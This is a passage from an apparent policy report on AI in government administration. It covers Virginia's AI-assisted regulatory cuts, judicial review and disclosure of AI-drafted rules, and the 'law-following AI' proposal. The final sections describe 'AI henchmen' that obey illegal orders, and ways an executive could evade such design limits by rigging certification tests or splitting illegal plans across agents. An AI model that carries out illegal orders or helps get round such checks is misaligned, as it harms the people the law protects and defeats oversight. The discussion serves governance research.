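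O'Keefe and colleagues leave open when friction from human decisions is essential to liberty and when a government could safely do without it. The evidence so far comes from a few scandals and one large study of contracts, and it probably makes friction look better than it is, because the harm friction causes is less likely to be recorded. Victims of a false debt can sue and win, which leaves a record, but royal commissions seldom report on families who wait an extra year for a house because a planning official is slow.

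Even so, there are strong reasons to require an agency to check the facts in each case before it takes something away. This would have prevented most of the harm in Robodebt and spared some of the foreign students. Software could sometimes do the checking. A program that emailed the restaurant for payslips would have helped the kitchen hand more than an official who approved the average without checking it. For grants, the check would have meant reading the proposal, which Fox and Cavanaugh admitted they had not done in at least one case.

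The government should also have to wait before a decision takes effect. DOGE cancelled grants immediately, claiming that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notice impossible, though the only urgency on record was DOGE's own. If the scholars had had 30 days to reply, some could have pointed out the mistakes before they lost any money, and a judge could have acted before the endowment stopped paying. The delay would do little harm to a legitimate programme, since a president who wants to fund different research can still do so a month later. Waiting makes less sense when the danger is immediate, as with a shipment of fireworks that is leaking powder.

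Officials need a way to get legal objections past anyone who wants to ignore them. The Australian lawyers were right in 2014, but their advice did not reach the cabinet. If a department's lawyers think a programme is illegal, a rule could at least require ministers to read that advice and record why they are going ahead. McDonald's email did not save any grants, but it became useful evidence that he had not made the decision. Ministers could still overrule officials and defend the choice in court, so officials would not have a veto.

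Silent delay and half-hearted work are much harder to justify. They slow down lawful policies as well as illegal ones, and the public can't see them. Voters would lose little if AI removed only these, but the same people often provide the useful checks. A commission lawyer who takes three months to return a draft because she dislikes the president may also be the only one who notices that it contradicts the statute. A president who replaced her with software would remove both the delay and the legal check.

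## Whether the outcome depends on who holds power

Some people think the software matters less than the person who directs it. They would welcome an honest president replacing obstructive lawyers with software, but would dread a corrupt one doing the same. Schneier and Sanders lean this way in *AI in Government*, where they call technology "separable from the humans who develop it, wield it and profit from it". They also cite the historian Melvin Kranzberg's view that technology is never neutral, but take him to mean that its effects depend on its users' choices and circumstances. The two statements are compatible because a tool with no aims of its own still serves the aims of whoever uses it.

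The best test would be a government that changed hands after it started using AI. Virginia comes close, because a Republican governor introduced AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025 and a Democrat succeeded him six months later.

### Ohio's clean-up

Schneier and Sanders write in *Democracy 2.0* that Ohio had already been using AI to revise its administrative code for about five years, and that the project's leaders talked of deleting millions of outdated, unnecessary or redundant words. They don't say how many rules were removed or who approved each deletion, so we learn more from their account about the project's ambition than about its effects.

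The number of words deleted is a poor measure of those effects. Regulation scholar Cary Coglianese made this point about Virginia in VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations*, saying that a quarter or a third of a state's rules might be text that nobody reads any more. Deleting one sentence could let landlords stop fitting smoke alarms, while a state could delete a million words of obsolete procedure without affecting anyone.

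Suppose a state's fire code and housing code both require smoke alarms in rented flats. Software splits the codes into separate provisions, compares them and marks the two rules as duplicates, and an official deletes one. If someone had instead asked which rules cost landlords money, the software would have marked both, and an official who approved the whole list would have ended the requirement. The database and the method of comparison would have been the same. A government that sided with tenants could use them to ask which common hazards the codes don't cover.

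Even deleting a rule because it duplicates another can remove a protection by accident. If fire inspectors enforce one rule and housing inspectors enforce the other, and the state has laid off most of its fire inspectors, repealing the housing rule will leave tenants less protected, even though its wording was redundant. Someone who had worked in either office would probably know this, but software that compares only the texts would not detect it.

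*AI in Government* accepts that officials could revise laws without a partisan aim, as people in Ireland have done without AI. But it calls the backers of the projects in Ohio, Virginia, Congress and DOGE explicitly ideological, and quotes a US senator who sees AI as "a force for deregulation". This gives Ohioans a reason to check later changes, but it doesn't show that Ohio's deletions did any harm, since someone who wants fewer rules may sensibly begin with the obsolete ones.

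### What Virginia counted as a cut

Glenn Youngkin became governor of Virginia in January 2022 and told agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by 25%. He created the four-person Office of Regulatory Management to supervise them. By July 2025 agencies had reported cuts of 26.8%. Youngkin then signed Executive Order 51, which added AI to the effort, and raised the target to 35%.

The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management announced a final reduction of 35.70% in requirements the day before he left. Its *End of Administration Report* (2026) defines a requirement as anything that says a regulated person or business "shall" or "must" do something, or must not do it. Agencies cut the total from 335,511 to 215,727.

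Many of those 119,784 requirements still exist in a milder form, because the office gave partial credit for loosening a rule. The cosmetology licensing board, for example, cut required training from 1,500 hours to 1,000 and received a third of the credit it would have got for abolishing the requirement.

The office credited the housing department with a 25.7% reduction in requirements, a figure the department had calculated from building costs. The department had 161,262 requirements, nearly half the state's total, and judged 98.5% of them critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it looked for another way to reach the target. It estimated that changes to the building code saved $24,102 on a typical new house, and divided this by $93,870, an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of building one.

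By the end, the department had recorded a reduction of 48,237 requirements, about 40% of the state's total reduction. Yet it had judged only about 2,400 of its requirements to be less than critical, so most of its reduction is probably a saving in dollars that the office converted into a number of rules. Cheaper houses may well be worth more to Virginians than thousands of deleted sentences, but someone who heard that the state had cut a third of its requirements would imagine that the rules themselves had been deleted.

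Agencies also removed more than 57,000 requirements by dropping outside documents that their regulations required people to follow, many of which they no longer enforced. They shortened their guidance documents by about half. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025), eleven agencies removed all their guidance from the state's regulatory website, usually because the material had never met the legal definition of guidance.

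Of the 66 agencies, 20 missed the original 25% target, even though Youngkin had created an office to enforce it and added AI for the last six months. Some agencies changed very little. The health department, for example, cut its requirements by 0.8% and made its guidance documents 4.9% longer. It is unclear from these figures whether health officials were obstructing an elected governor or defending rules that keep restaurant kitchens clean.

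### What the AI tool added

*Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) describes an AI tool that would scan all the state's regulations and guidance and flag places where a regulation contradicted a statute, repeated something or could be shorter. Vulcan Technologies supplied the tool, which it calls Justinian. VPM News reports that Justinian divides regulations and laws into separate provisions, then uses many AI agents to find possible changes and draft new wording.

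Agencies received the results and chose what to cut. Reeve Bull, who ran the Office of Regulatory Management, called the tool "another set of eyes". The Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order* says agencies had four weeks to report the changes they planned. The tool was only advisory, but an agency short of its target had a reason to accept as many suggestions as possible.

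The state's total rose from 26.8% to 35.7%, or by roughly 30,000 requirements, in the six months after Youngkin signed the order. The office didn't say how many of these the tool had found. Agencies had probably begun some of the changes before they received the tool's reports, since repealing a regulation usually takes months.

The evidence on guidance documents is clearer, and it suggests that AI contributed little. Agencies had already cut 47.9% of the words by July 2025 and had reached only 49.69% by January. The office said almost all of the reduction came from removing whole documents. Vulcan's tool could read every document in the state, and it suggested shortening most of the remaining ones by 10% to 50%. But agency staff still had to check and adopt the new versions, and many agencies told the office they didn't have time to make the cuts.

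Some of the tool's other mistakes came more from Virginia's records than from AI. The state's regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them and almost never cite federal law, so the tool had to search all of Virginia and federal law to find the rest. The office called this slow and "prone to producing false positives". For example, a rule on nursing home kitchens might cite one state statute even though the state wrote the rule to meet a federal programme's requirement. If the tool missed that requirement, it would wrongly report that the rule went beyond the law. A cautious governor would want someone to check this before acting on it, but one who badly wanted another 10% might not check carefully.

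Schneier and Sanders predicted that people would like or fear this kind of automation depending on whether they sided with those in power. In Virginia, VPM News contacted likely opponents of the project (prominent environmental and housing groups and several Democratic lawmakers), and all indicated that they weren't following it. This fits better with another of Schneier and Sanders's predictions, that governments will adopt AI first where the public is watching least.

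Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, told VPM News that San Francisco's and Virginia's use of AI on their own rules showed "enormous bipartisan agreement". The two cases are some evidence that both parties are willing to use such software. But Democrats in San Francisco and Republicans in Richmond could use the same software and still disagree about nearly everything it should delete.

### What Virginia's next governor did

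Abigail Spanberger took office on January 17, 2026. The day before, the Office of Regulatory Management had urged the next administration in its closing report to keep the office and continue the AI reviews. Spanberger left Youngkin's two main orders on regulation in force for more than five months. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *100 Days Report* (2026) lists her early achievements but does not mention the AI reviews.

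On June 30 she signed a replacement, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 17* (2026). It rescinded both of Youngkin's orders, along with all guidance about the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot", and referred to the "former" Office of Regulatory Management. It did not restore any of the rules that agencies had cut, or forbid agencies from using AI to review the rest. The order doesn't mention Vulcan, whose contract was due to end in August 2025, so there may have been no contract left to cancel.

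There appears to be no public record of Spanberger's administration using Vulcan's tool for its own purposes. Judging by their titles in the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* (2026), none of the orders and directives she had issued by October 23 concerned AI review of regulations. In September, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) created a task force to respond to risks from companies that develop AI. Spanberger has mostly treated AI as something the state needs protection from, whereas Youngkin used it to cut regulation.

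Schneier and Sanders expected a new leader to take over an automated bureaucracy by rewriting its instructions. Governor Spanberger ended the project instead. This is only weak evidence against their prediction, because Virginia had never automated its bureaucracy. Officials still made the decisions, so she could get what she wanted by giving them different orders.

Youngkin's results have lasted better than his methods. Spanberger abolished the office and AI reviews he had created with a single executive order, because he had created them by executive order. But a regulation that an agency has properly repealed stays repealed until the agency adopts it again. Supporters of his approach seem to have recognized that executive orders are easy to reverse. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has adopted one that would create a similar office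 by statute, so a governor could not abolish it without the legislature.

The Republican delegate Michael Webert criticised Spanberger's order in Cardinal News (2026) without mentioning the AI tool. He accepted that a new governor may regulate differently, but objected that she had made it harder for the public to see what regulation costs. She had dropped the annual list of planned regulations, some of the economic analysis and the common baseline for measuring whether the regulatory burden was growing.

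Webert's complaint is partly right. The state's budget department still has to publish an economic analysis of each proposed regulation under the standard process, and agencies still have to review their rules every four years. But without a common baseline, Virginians will find it hard to compare the two governors. If agencies add 20,000 requirements by 2030, there may be no official count of the increase.

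The two governors also agree on more than is apparent from their orders. Spanberger told agencies to regulate with the "least possible intrusion" into people's lives, and she has appointed a commission to remove unnecessary requirements for building houses. A voter who cares mainly about house prices might notice little change.

### How better tools could widen the swings

If both parties wanted very different policies and both had AI that carried out their wishes, policy would swing further each time power changed hands. In an example with numbers invented for this report, two parties alternate in office, one wanting policy at +1 and the other at −1. Each term, the party in office closes a share *c* of the distance between the current policy and the one it wants.

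Suppose policy starts at 0 and *c* is 0.59, the share of a president's intent that survived five layers of officials in the earlier illustration. The first party moves policy to 0.59. The second party then has 1.59 to cover, manages 59% of it and ends its term at −0.35. After a few more terms, policy settles into a regular swing between +*x* and −*x*. The party that wants +1 inherits −*x* and has to finish at +*x*:

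−*x* + *c*(1 + *x*) = *x*, which gives *x* = *c* ÷ (2 − *c*)

| How officials or AI perform | Share closed per term | Policy swings between |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers of officials, each losing a share of what reaches it | 0.59 | +0.42 and −0.42 |
| AI in all five layers | 0.95 | +0.90 and −0.90 |
| Officials who all drop the same part of an order | 0.90 | +0.82 and −0.82 |
| AI that drops the same part in every layer | 0.99 | +0.98 and −0.98 |

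In the first pair of rows, AI more than doubles the swing. In the second pair it adds much less.

Neither party gets more of what it wants on average. With AI, policy is about 0.49 closer to the ideal of a first-party supporter while her party governs, and 0.49 further away while it doesn't. If her unhappiness grows in proportion to the distance, the two effects cancel out. But if the last stretch away from her ideal hurts more than the first, as it would for someone who could tolerate higher taxes but not losing her disability benefit, AI leaves her worse off overall. The same is true of the other party's supporters. A moderate who wants policy at 0 is worse off whichever party governs.

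Large swings also cause problems that the example leaves out. A builder who has to meet one insulation standard this year and another in four years may put off building. On the other hand, voters might choose more carefully if they knew the winner could keep campaign promises. Some people support extreme candidates because they expect officials and courts to weaken whatever the candidates promise, and those people would have to reconsider. Parties might then move closer to the middle, which would make the swings smaller.

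### Why repeal may be easier than building

The example also assumes that AI helps both parties equally, but it may help a party that wants to repeal rules more than one that wants to run programmes. An agency can finish a repeal by publishing text. It needs inspectors, cars and a budget to start inspecting nursing homes, and a model can't provide these, even if it can write an excellent inspection manual.

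Suppose the party at −1 mostly wants to repeal policies, so AI raises its share to 0.95, while the party at +1 mostly wants to build new ones and stays at 0.59. Policy then swings between +0.20 and −0.94, with an average of −0.37. On average, policy now favours the party of repeal, even though each party still holds office half the time and voters haven't changed their minds.

Procedure can add to this. Under Spanberger's order, Virginia agencies can use a fast-track process for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. The budget department and the responsible cabinet secretary have up to 54 days in total to review a fast-track change, compared with up to 122 days across the three stages of an ordinary regulation. Neither figure includes drafting, public comments or the reviews by the attorney general and the governor's office. Deleting a rule that nobody enforces could easily qualify for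 the fast track. Bringing back an expensive duty for landlords probably couldn't, even if an earlier governor had removed the same duty with little fuss.

Some benefit programmes would gain just as much from AI. *AI in Government* suggests using it for a first review of documents in Social Security disability claims, and says that about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision. Most of that work is reading files, so a government that wanted to help claimants could speed it up without hiring many people. AI probably favours whichever side's plans involve more paperwork and less physical work. This will often be the side that wants to repeal things, but a party that wants to expand cash benefits could gain more than one that wants to build a wall.

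### Leaders who stay in office

The swings in the example happen only if the other party later takes power. But a party that controls the government more tightly can use that control to win elections. For example, it could approve benefits faster in marginal districts just before a vote, or use AI to audit its opponents' taxes with few accomplices.

A modest electoral advantage can keep a party in power much longer. A governing party with an even chance of winning each election will serve an average of two terms in a row. If its chance rises to 80%, the average rises to five. Virginia has an unusual protection against this, because its governors can't serve consecutive terms. Youngkin had to leave in January 2026 however well his tools worked, although his party could have kept the office.

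The United Arab Emirates, which plans to use AI in lawmaking, is close to the opposite case. The country is a federation of seven emirates under hereditary rulers, with no opposition party that could take over the software. Its Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, can discuss draft laws but can't ultimately block them.

The same arithmetic suggests that AI may change the final outcome less in such a country than in a democracy with regular elections. A ruler whose officials carry out only 59% of what remains of his aim each term has achieved 59% of it after one term, 83% after two and 93% after three. With AI he could reach 95% in the first. Friction only delays a ruler who never leaves office, but it can keep a president with four years from achieving his aim at all. People in the Emirates do, however, have fewer ways to reverse a bad law once the ruler has made it.

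Emirati rulers could still gain in ways that have little to do with resistance. A minister might use a model to compare local and federal law and find where one emirate's licensing rules contradict the federal ones. A foreign shopkeeper who needs two licences for one shop would be glad if the government fixed this. But she has no vote, so she could do nothing if the minister used the same comparison to find the emirate with the softest rules on deporting workers.

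China shows that even a check on legality can serve central control. Local legislatures there have to file their regulations with the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which can annul those that conflict with national law. AI would suit this work, since Vulcan's tool already does much the same when it compares Virginia regulations with statutes. In Virginia, that comparison can hold an agency to a law passed by elected legislators. But the Communist Party controls China's national legislature, so better comparisons there would mainly make local governments follow the party's leaders more closely. They could also protect residents from a city's illegal fines, so more central control can sometimes help ordinary people. But nobody there could use the tool to hold the party's leaders to a law they dislike.

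### What use decides and what design decides

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the philosopher Langdon Winner argued against the idea that only a tool's users matter. His two arguments lead to different conclusions about AI in government.

Winner's first argument is that a design can settle a political dispute in one side's favour and keep favouring that side after people have forgotten the dispute. His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He reported that Robert Moses, who planned the roads, had the bridges built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed this, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway. The general point doesn't depend on Moses's motives, since a low bridge blocks buses whatever the reason it was built that way.

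Virginia's count of requirements recorded every "shall" and "must" as a burden but did not record injuries prevented. A governor who required smoke alarms to make flats safer would have got a worse score for it. Jones has said that Vulcan's tool can help with any policy goal, and that may be true of the software. But the office using it measured success by how much it removed, and Spanberger could not have used that measure to show voters the benefits of a new protection.

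The search would have been easier to reverse. Vulcan's agents started from the regulations and looked for the statutes behind them, which is a good way to find rules that the legislature never asked for. Someone could instead start from the statutes and look for the regulations that carry them out. That search would find duties that the legislature had imposed and agencies had neglected, such as yearly lead tests in schools that a law requires but no agency has written a rule for. Both searches could use the same database, so here the result depends mainly on the user's aims.

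Winner's second argument is that some technologies require a particular kind of authority wherever people adopt them. A country with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them, whether or not it is a democracy. In *Democracy 2.0*, Schneier and Sanders come close to saying this about AI when they attribute central control to "the nature of automation". If they are right, central control doesn't depend on who holds power.

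A state could probably automate a lot of work without giving its governor much more control. It could give each inspector a separate assistant that takes instructions only from her, or require the legislature to approve every change to a shared model's instructions. Automated government leaves people more choice than atomic bombs do, because they can design it to concentrate power or to spread it. Whoever takes office next then has to work with that design. However, a leader who is buying a system for the whole government has an obvious reason to choose one that concentrates power.

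Winner's example of a Chicago factory is closer to the replacement of officials than his examples of the bridges or the bomb. In the 1880s, the factory's owner, who made reaping machines, installed new equipment for moulding iron. It made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run it, and he wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. He abandoned the equipment after three years, by which time the union was gone. Bull expected Virginia's AI reviews to lead to "much smaller" teams of state employees, but Spanberger ended the reviews within a year, before they had replaced many people. If a governor had used software to replace an agency's lawyers for a full term, his successor could switch it off just as quickly, but she would then have to find and train new lawyers, and much of her four-year term might pass before they knew the rules well enough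 to help her.

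## Whether courts, disclosure rules and design limits can bind any government

Winner's examples suggest that a country could build limits into automated government before knowing who will run it. People have proposed doing this through courts, disclosure rules, the design of AI systems, suppliers' contracts and new statutes. A limit matters most under a government that wants to be rid of it, so each proposal should be judged by whether it would still work under such a government. If one president chooses to publish his agencies' AI instructions, that doesn't show that a publication rule would bind another who wants to hide them.

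### How a court could reject a rule that AI drafted

Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes its looser fireworks rule after a model has written most of it, and a group of hand surgeons sues. The judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation quotes the usual standard from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case, which requires a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Judges were applying this test to a new president's repeals long before AI could write one. In *State Farm*, the Reagan administration lost after repealing a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

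The easiest argument for the surgeons to make would be that the model got a fact wrong. If it cites a nonexistent study to show that injuries are falling, they can look for the study and tell the judge they couldn't find it. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a May 2026 memo for Public Citizen, Skerry warns that staff would have to verify every item a model relied on and look for evidence it had missed. She thinks this would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence from the start.

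A rule can also fail because the reasons for it are missing. The Yale Journal on Regulation article on government contracts warns that officials short of time may let a tool meant to support their decision make it for them, leaving a record with a conclusion but no weighing of alternatives. The same can happen with rules. If the commission's file records only that a 100-milligram powder limit is "optimal", the judge has no reasoning to review.

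Agencies could get into similar trouble with public comments. According to a Bloomberg report that SEJ summarises, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Suppose a surgeon writes in support of the fireworks rule but says its injury table counts each patient twice. The software would correctly record her as a supporter. If nobody read the comment itself, the commission would leave a significant comment unanswered and give the rule's opponents a reason to sue.

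Two other arguments are less certain. An agency can't rely on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, and the Center for Progressive Reform points out that a model trained on internet forums may have absorbed racist or sexist factors without the agency knowing. The surgeons would struggle to prove that this affected the powder limit. Skerry cites Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, which thinks courts could plausibly read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring substantive human involvement in rulemaking. She concludes that the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini probably wouldn't survive. That seems too confident, because a department lawyer who edits a draft and defends its reasoning may well be involved enough.

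This kind of review is strong against an unwilling president because the surgeons can sue and the judge can rule without his permission. But it mostly catches mistakes that outsiders can find in the published rule and the record behind it. As models improve, they should make fewer of these mistakes, so the surgeons will have to rely more on showing how the commission used AI.

### What challengers can't see

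People who want to challenge an agency's improper use of AI may never be able to show that it happened. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that they first have to know which rules AI helped to write (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and readers can't reliably detect it. Software that claims to recognise AI writing wouldn't help much, since officials can edit the text, and the software could mistake the stiff, repetitive prose that government lawyers wrote long before ChatGPT for AI writing.

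The presumption of regularity makes this harder. Courts assume that officials did their work properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains that judges ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about the process it followed, the record it relied on and its reasons. If the surgeons asked for the commission's prompts, the government could reply that the official record was complete. Since *Overton Park*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, challengers have usually needed a strong showing of bad faith before they can question officials about how they reached a decision. The surgeons would have trouble getting the prompts because the evidence they would need to obtain them is in the prompts themselves.

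Dooling thinks AI can legitimately assist with rules, but that policy decisions are "human terrain". Her concern about outside help goes back further than AI. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter studied the contractors that some understaffed agencies hire to write rules. They warned that relying on contractors could weaken an agency's reasoning, create conflicts of interest and eventually leave the agency unable to write rules itself.

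Dooling writes in the paper's abstract that contractors had been eroding the assumption that agencies write their own rules and that AI "undermines it completely". This is an overstatement if an official still checks and signs the text, but using AI is certainly easier to hide than hiring a contractor. A journalist or congressional committee may find a consulting firm's contract and invoices, whereas an official can paste a statute into a chatbot and leave only a log that the agency controls.

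The presumption can weaken if a government abuses it. Kranz says it has come under scrutiny in recent years as courts question the federal government's explanations. A judge who has caught an agency giving a false account will probably ask more questions next time. That gives officials some reason to be honest, but it works only after someone has exposed a lie, and another judge may still believe the agency.

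### The closest ruling so far

No court appears to have struck down a regulation because AI drafted it. The closest ruling is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the case about the humanities grants that DOGE cancelled. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that cancelling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary and capricious. The judge instead ruled for them on the basis of the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE's lack of legal authority.

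The case therefore gives little guidance on whether AI-drafted rules would survive review for arbitrariness, though one of its facts could matter in such a review. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that DOGE staff asked ChatGPT which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion without telling it how they defined the term. An agency that used such answers to justify a rule would struggle to explain what standard it had applied.

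McMahon's ruling also shows how a detailed statute helps a court. Congress had listed what the endowment's head may do if a recipient fails to carry out a project's purposes, such as counting the failure against future applications or requiring a disclaimer. McMahon could point out that the list did not include cancelling grants because a new administration disagreed with them. If Congress had only told the endowment to support good scholarship, she would have had less to enforce.

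Even so, the decision took 13 months. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft. The grant was to run from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, and the judge ruled a week after that period ended. A president who cares mostly about the next year could accept a loss that comes this late.

### Making agencies say how they used AI

Disclosure could give challengers the evidence they lack. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests a way to request it under existing law. Ascher's employer, Governing for Impact, submitted a public comment on the proposed rule that later made some career federal staff easier to fire. The group asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI and, if so, which product, what prompts it had entered, what output it had received, how staff had used and checked that output, and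 whether anyone outside the agency had been involved.

Ascher relies on two duties that courts already recognise. An agency must disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule, and if it uses a computer model, it must explain the model's assumptions and methods. Judges developed the second duty for models that estimate things like air pollution, and it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that rewrites a paragraph. Ascher concedes that some uses may fall outside both duties, but he thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure.

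The surgeons could copy this with almost no effort, and the prompts might be revealing. "Compare the injuries expected under each powder limit" and "Write the strongest case for a higher limit" could produce equally polished text, but only the first is a request for analysis. The commission would probably object that prompts are like internal drafts, which agencies can often keep private.

An agency that wanted to evade the question could reply that staff had used approved software in line with its policies, and the presumption of regularity would protect that answer too. Asking would still help the surgeons, because if the prompts later leaked, a vague answer would look evasive and a false one would be good evidence of bad faith. Where the law allows it, officials who prefer not to answer at all can issue the rule without inviting comments first.

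Skerry wants agencies to disclose more than they do now. Public Citizen opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking, so she offers her recommendations as guardrails in case agencies use it anyway. Agencies would have to disclose which AI they used for each rule, when and how, and label documents that AI wrote in whole or in part. She also calls for testing before use, human checks on the output, consultation with federal workers' unions, a complaints procedure, and published comparisons of AI with human alternatives.

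In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. The housing department left out an AI tool called SweetREX, although its employees had reviewed the tool's recommendations. Agencies can easily evade a disclosure rule if they face no penalty for omissions.

Congress could add a penalty by letting courts set aside any rule whose AI use the agency had concealed. The agency's lawyers would then have a reason to insist on disclosure, since they would have to defend the rule. But a chemical company could also challenge a good safety rule because one employee had made undisclosed use of a chatbot to tidy a footnote. The penalty would therefore have to apply only to important uses, such as choosing what to repeal, drafting the reasons or answering comments. Labeling every use would also tell readers very little once every agency used AI for something.

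### What the government learns when it buys AI

An agency can't disclose what its supplier hasn't told it. The Center for Progressive Reform blames this partly on Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, a procedure that goes back to a 1994 statute. It lets agencies buy commercial goods quickly on roughly the same terms as any other customer, and requires them to do so wherever possible. This makes sense for goods like office chairs, but a company that sells its AI model this way usually doesn't have to hand over information about the training data or logs that would let someone audit it.

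The centre wants agencies that use AI in rulemaking to buy it under Part 15 instead, which lets them negotiate special terms. They could then ask how the developer trained the model and demand the right to audit it. The centre accepts that this would be slower.

Training information might help a judge less than the centre hopes. Learning that a model was trained on several billion web pages wouldn't show whether a sexist post on one of them had influenced a mortgage rule. Tests by outsiders would be more useful, such as giving the model the same loan file with a man's name and then a woman's. Part 15 also lets an agency negotiate for such tests but doesn't require it to, and officials who don't want to know how a model behaves won't pay extra for them.

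White House guidance on buying AI also changed with the administration. Under President Biden, the White House budget office told agencies to require documentation about some AI systems. The Trump administration replaced that memo with one focused on privacy, government data and buying American AI. An executive that writes its own disclosure rules will probably drop them when it no longer wants them.

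Agencies may get better advice on handling public comments. On October 26, 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, asked for input for a study of how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer these comments. Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026) notes that the request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically, and expects agencies to follow the conference's eventual recommendations promptly. The recommendations won't be binding, so an agency that wanted to hide its use of AI could ignore them. They might still help the surgeons a little, because a judge may be more suspicious of an agency that departs from the usual practice without saying why.

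### AI that refuses illegal orders

Courts and disclosure mostly work after an official has acted. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want an earlier safeguard for AI agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert. These agents would serve their users loyally but refuse illegal instructions, unlike an "AI henchman", which is loyal and breaks the law whenever this benefits its user. They think following the law is especially important for AI agents in government.

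The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, such as lawyers and estate agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the idea, explains that such agents have always had their own duty to obey the law, partly so that their clients can't profit by passing harm on to others. Older proposals for law-abiding computers usually involved translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read a statute, look up recent cases and ask a lawyer about the difficult ones.

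In their best example, a prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's order for the pharmacy to stop the medicine. The prisoner loses some of his sight before his lawyer can get to court. He can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages.

If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might get nothing. The agent isn't a "person" he can sue, the pharmacy staff were deceived, and many states can refuse to be sued. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on lawsuits. They propose that the government test agents before giving them sensitive jobs and reject any that don't follow the law reliably enough. Congress could also let victims sue the government directly, let courts cancel decisions made by AI henchmen, or require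 agencies to run agents only on chips that reject uncertified ones.

A president who wanted to escape design limits on AI could first try to control the test that models must pass. If his appointees wrote the test and set the pass mark, a model that would carry out illegal orders could pass. After *Slaughter*, creating an independent commission to do the testing wouldn't help much, because he could probably fire its members. Congress could give the job to its own audit office instead, but it would then need a way to stop the executive from using a model that failed.

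He could also divide an illegal plan into harmless parts. When DOGE's Justin Fox asked ChatGPT whether a grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, he broke no law until he used the answers to cancel grants. To catch this, a law-following model would have had to know his plan, which he could have left out. This might also work for tax audits of the president's opponents, since one agent could compile a list of names and another could open an audit of each.

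*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on what someone intended, which is hard to apply to software, and that others allow actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them very fast or on a huge scale. One official who reads a stranger's public posts does little damage, but a million agents could watch the whole country that way without any of them breaking the law. Even *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI as only "plausibly desirable".

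### Who tells the AI what the law requires

Officials and judges often disagree about the law. Suppose the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, says the safety statute allows the president's looser fireworks limits, but a district judge rules that it doesn't. The commission's AI agent would then have to decide whether to clear a shipment that meets the new limits but not the old ones.

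O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle how an AI agent should decide what a statute requires. The agent could interpret the statute itself, but a model with eccentric legal views might then disrupt a lawful programme. They lean towards having the agent predict how a court would decide. It would have to ignore some facts that affect outcomes, such as whether the agency could bribe the judge or hide a document. Federal judges already make a similar prediction when they apply a state's law and its highest court hasn't ruled on the point.

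Predicting how courts would rule doesn't help with questions that courts never hear, and some legal limits on the executive, especially in national security, are unlikely ever to come before a judge. The Office of Legal Counsel often settles those questions within the executive branch, because the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind everyone who works there.

If the agent had to accept those interpretations, the safeguard would fail the test, because a president who wanted to do something illegal would only need to appoint lawyers willing to call it legal. If Congress told the agent to reject them, the president could argue that Congress had taken away part of his constitutional power, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* might help him. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open too.

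A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Congress could require agents to obey any court order addressed to their agency, unless a higher court suspends it, and leave the harder questions to people. Such an order already binds the government in the case it decides, even if the government's lawyers think the judge was wrong. In the fireworks example, the agent would hold the shipment if the judge had blocked the new limits. But someone would have to make sure the agent received the order, since an agency that controlled everything the agent read could leave it out.

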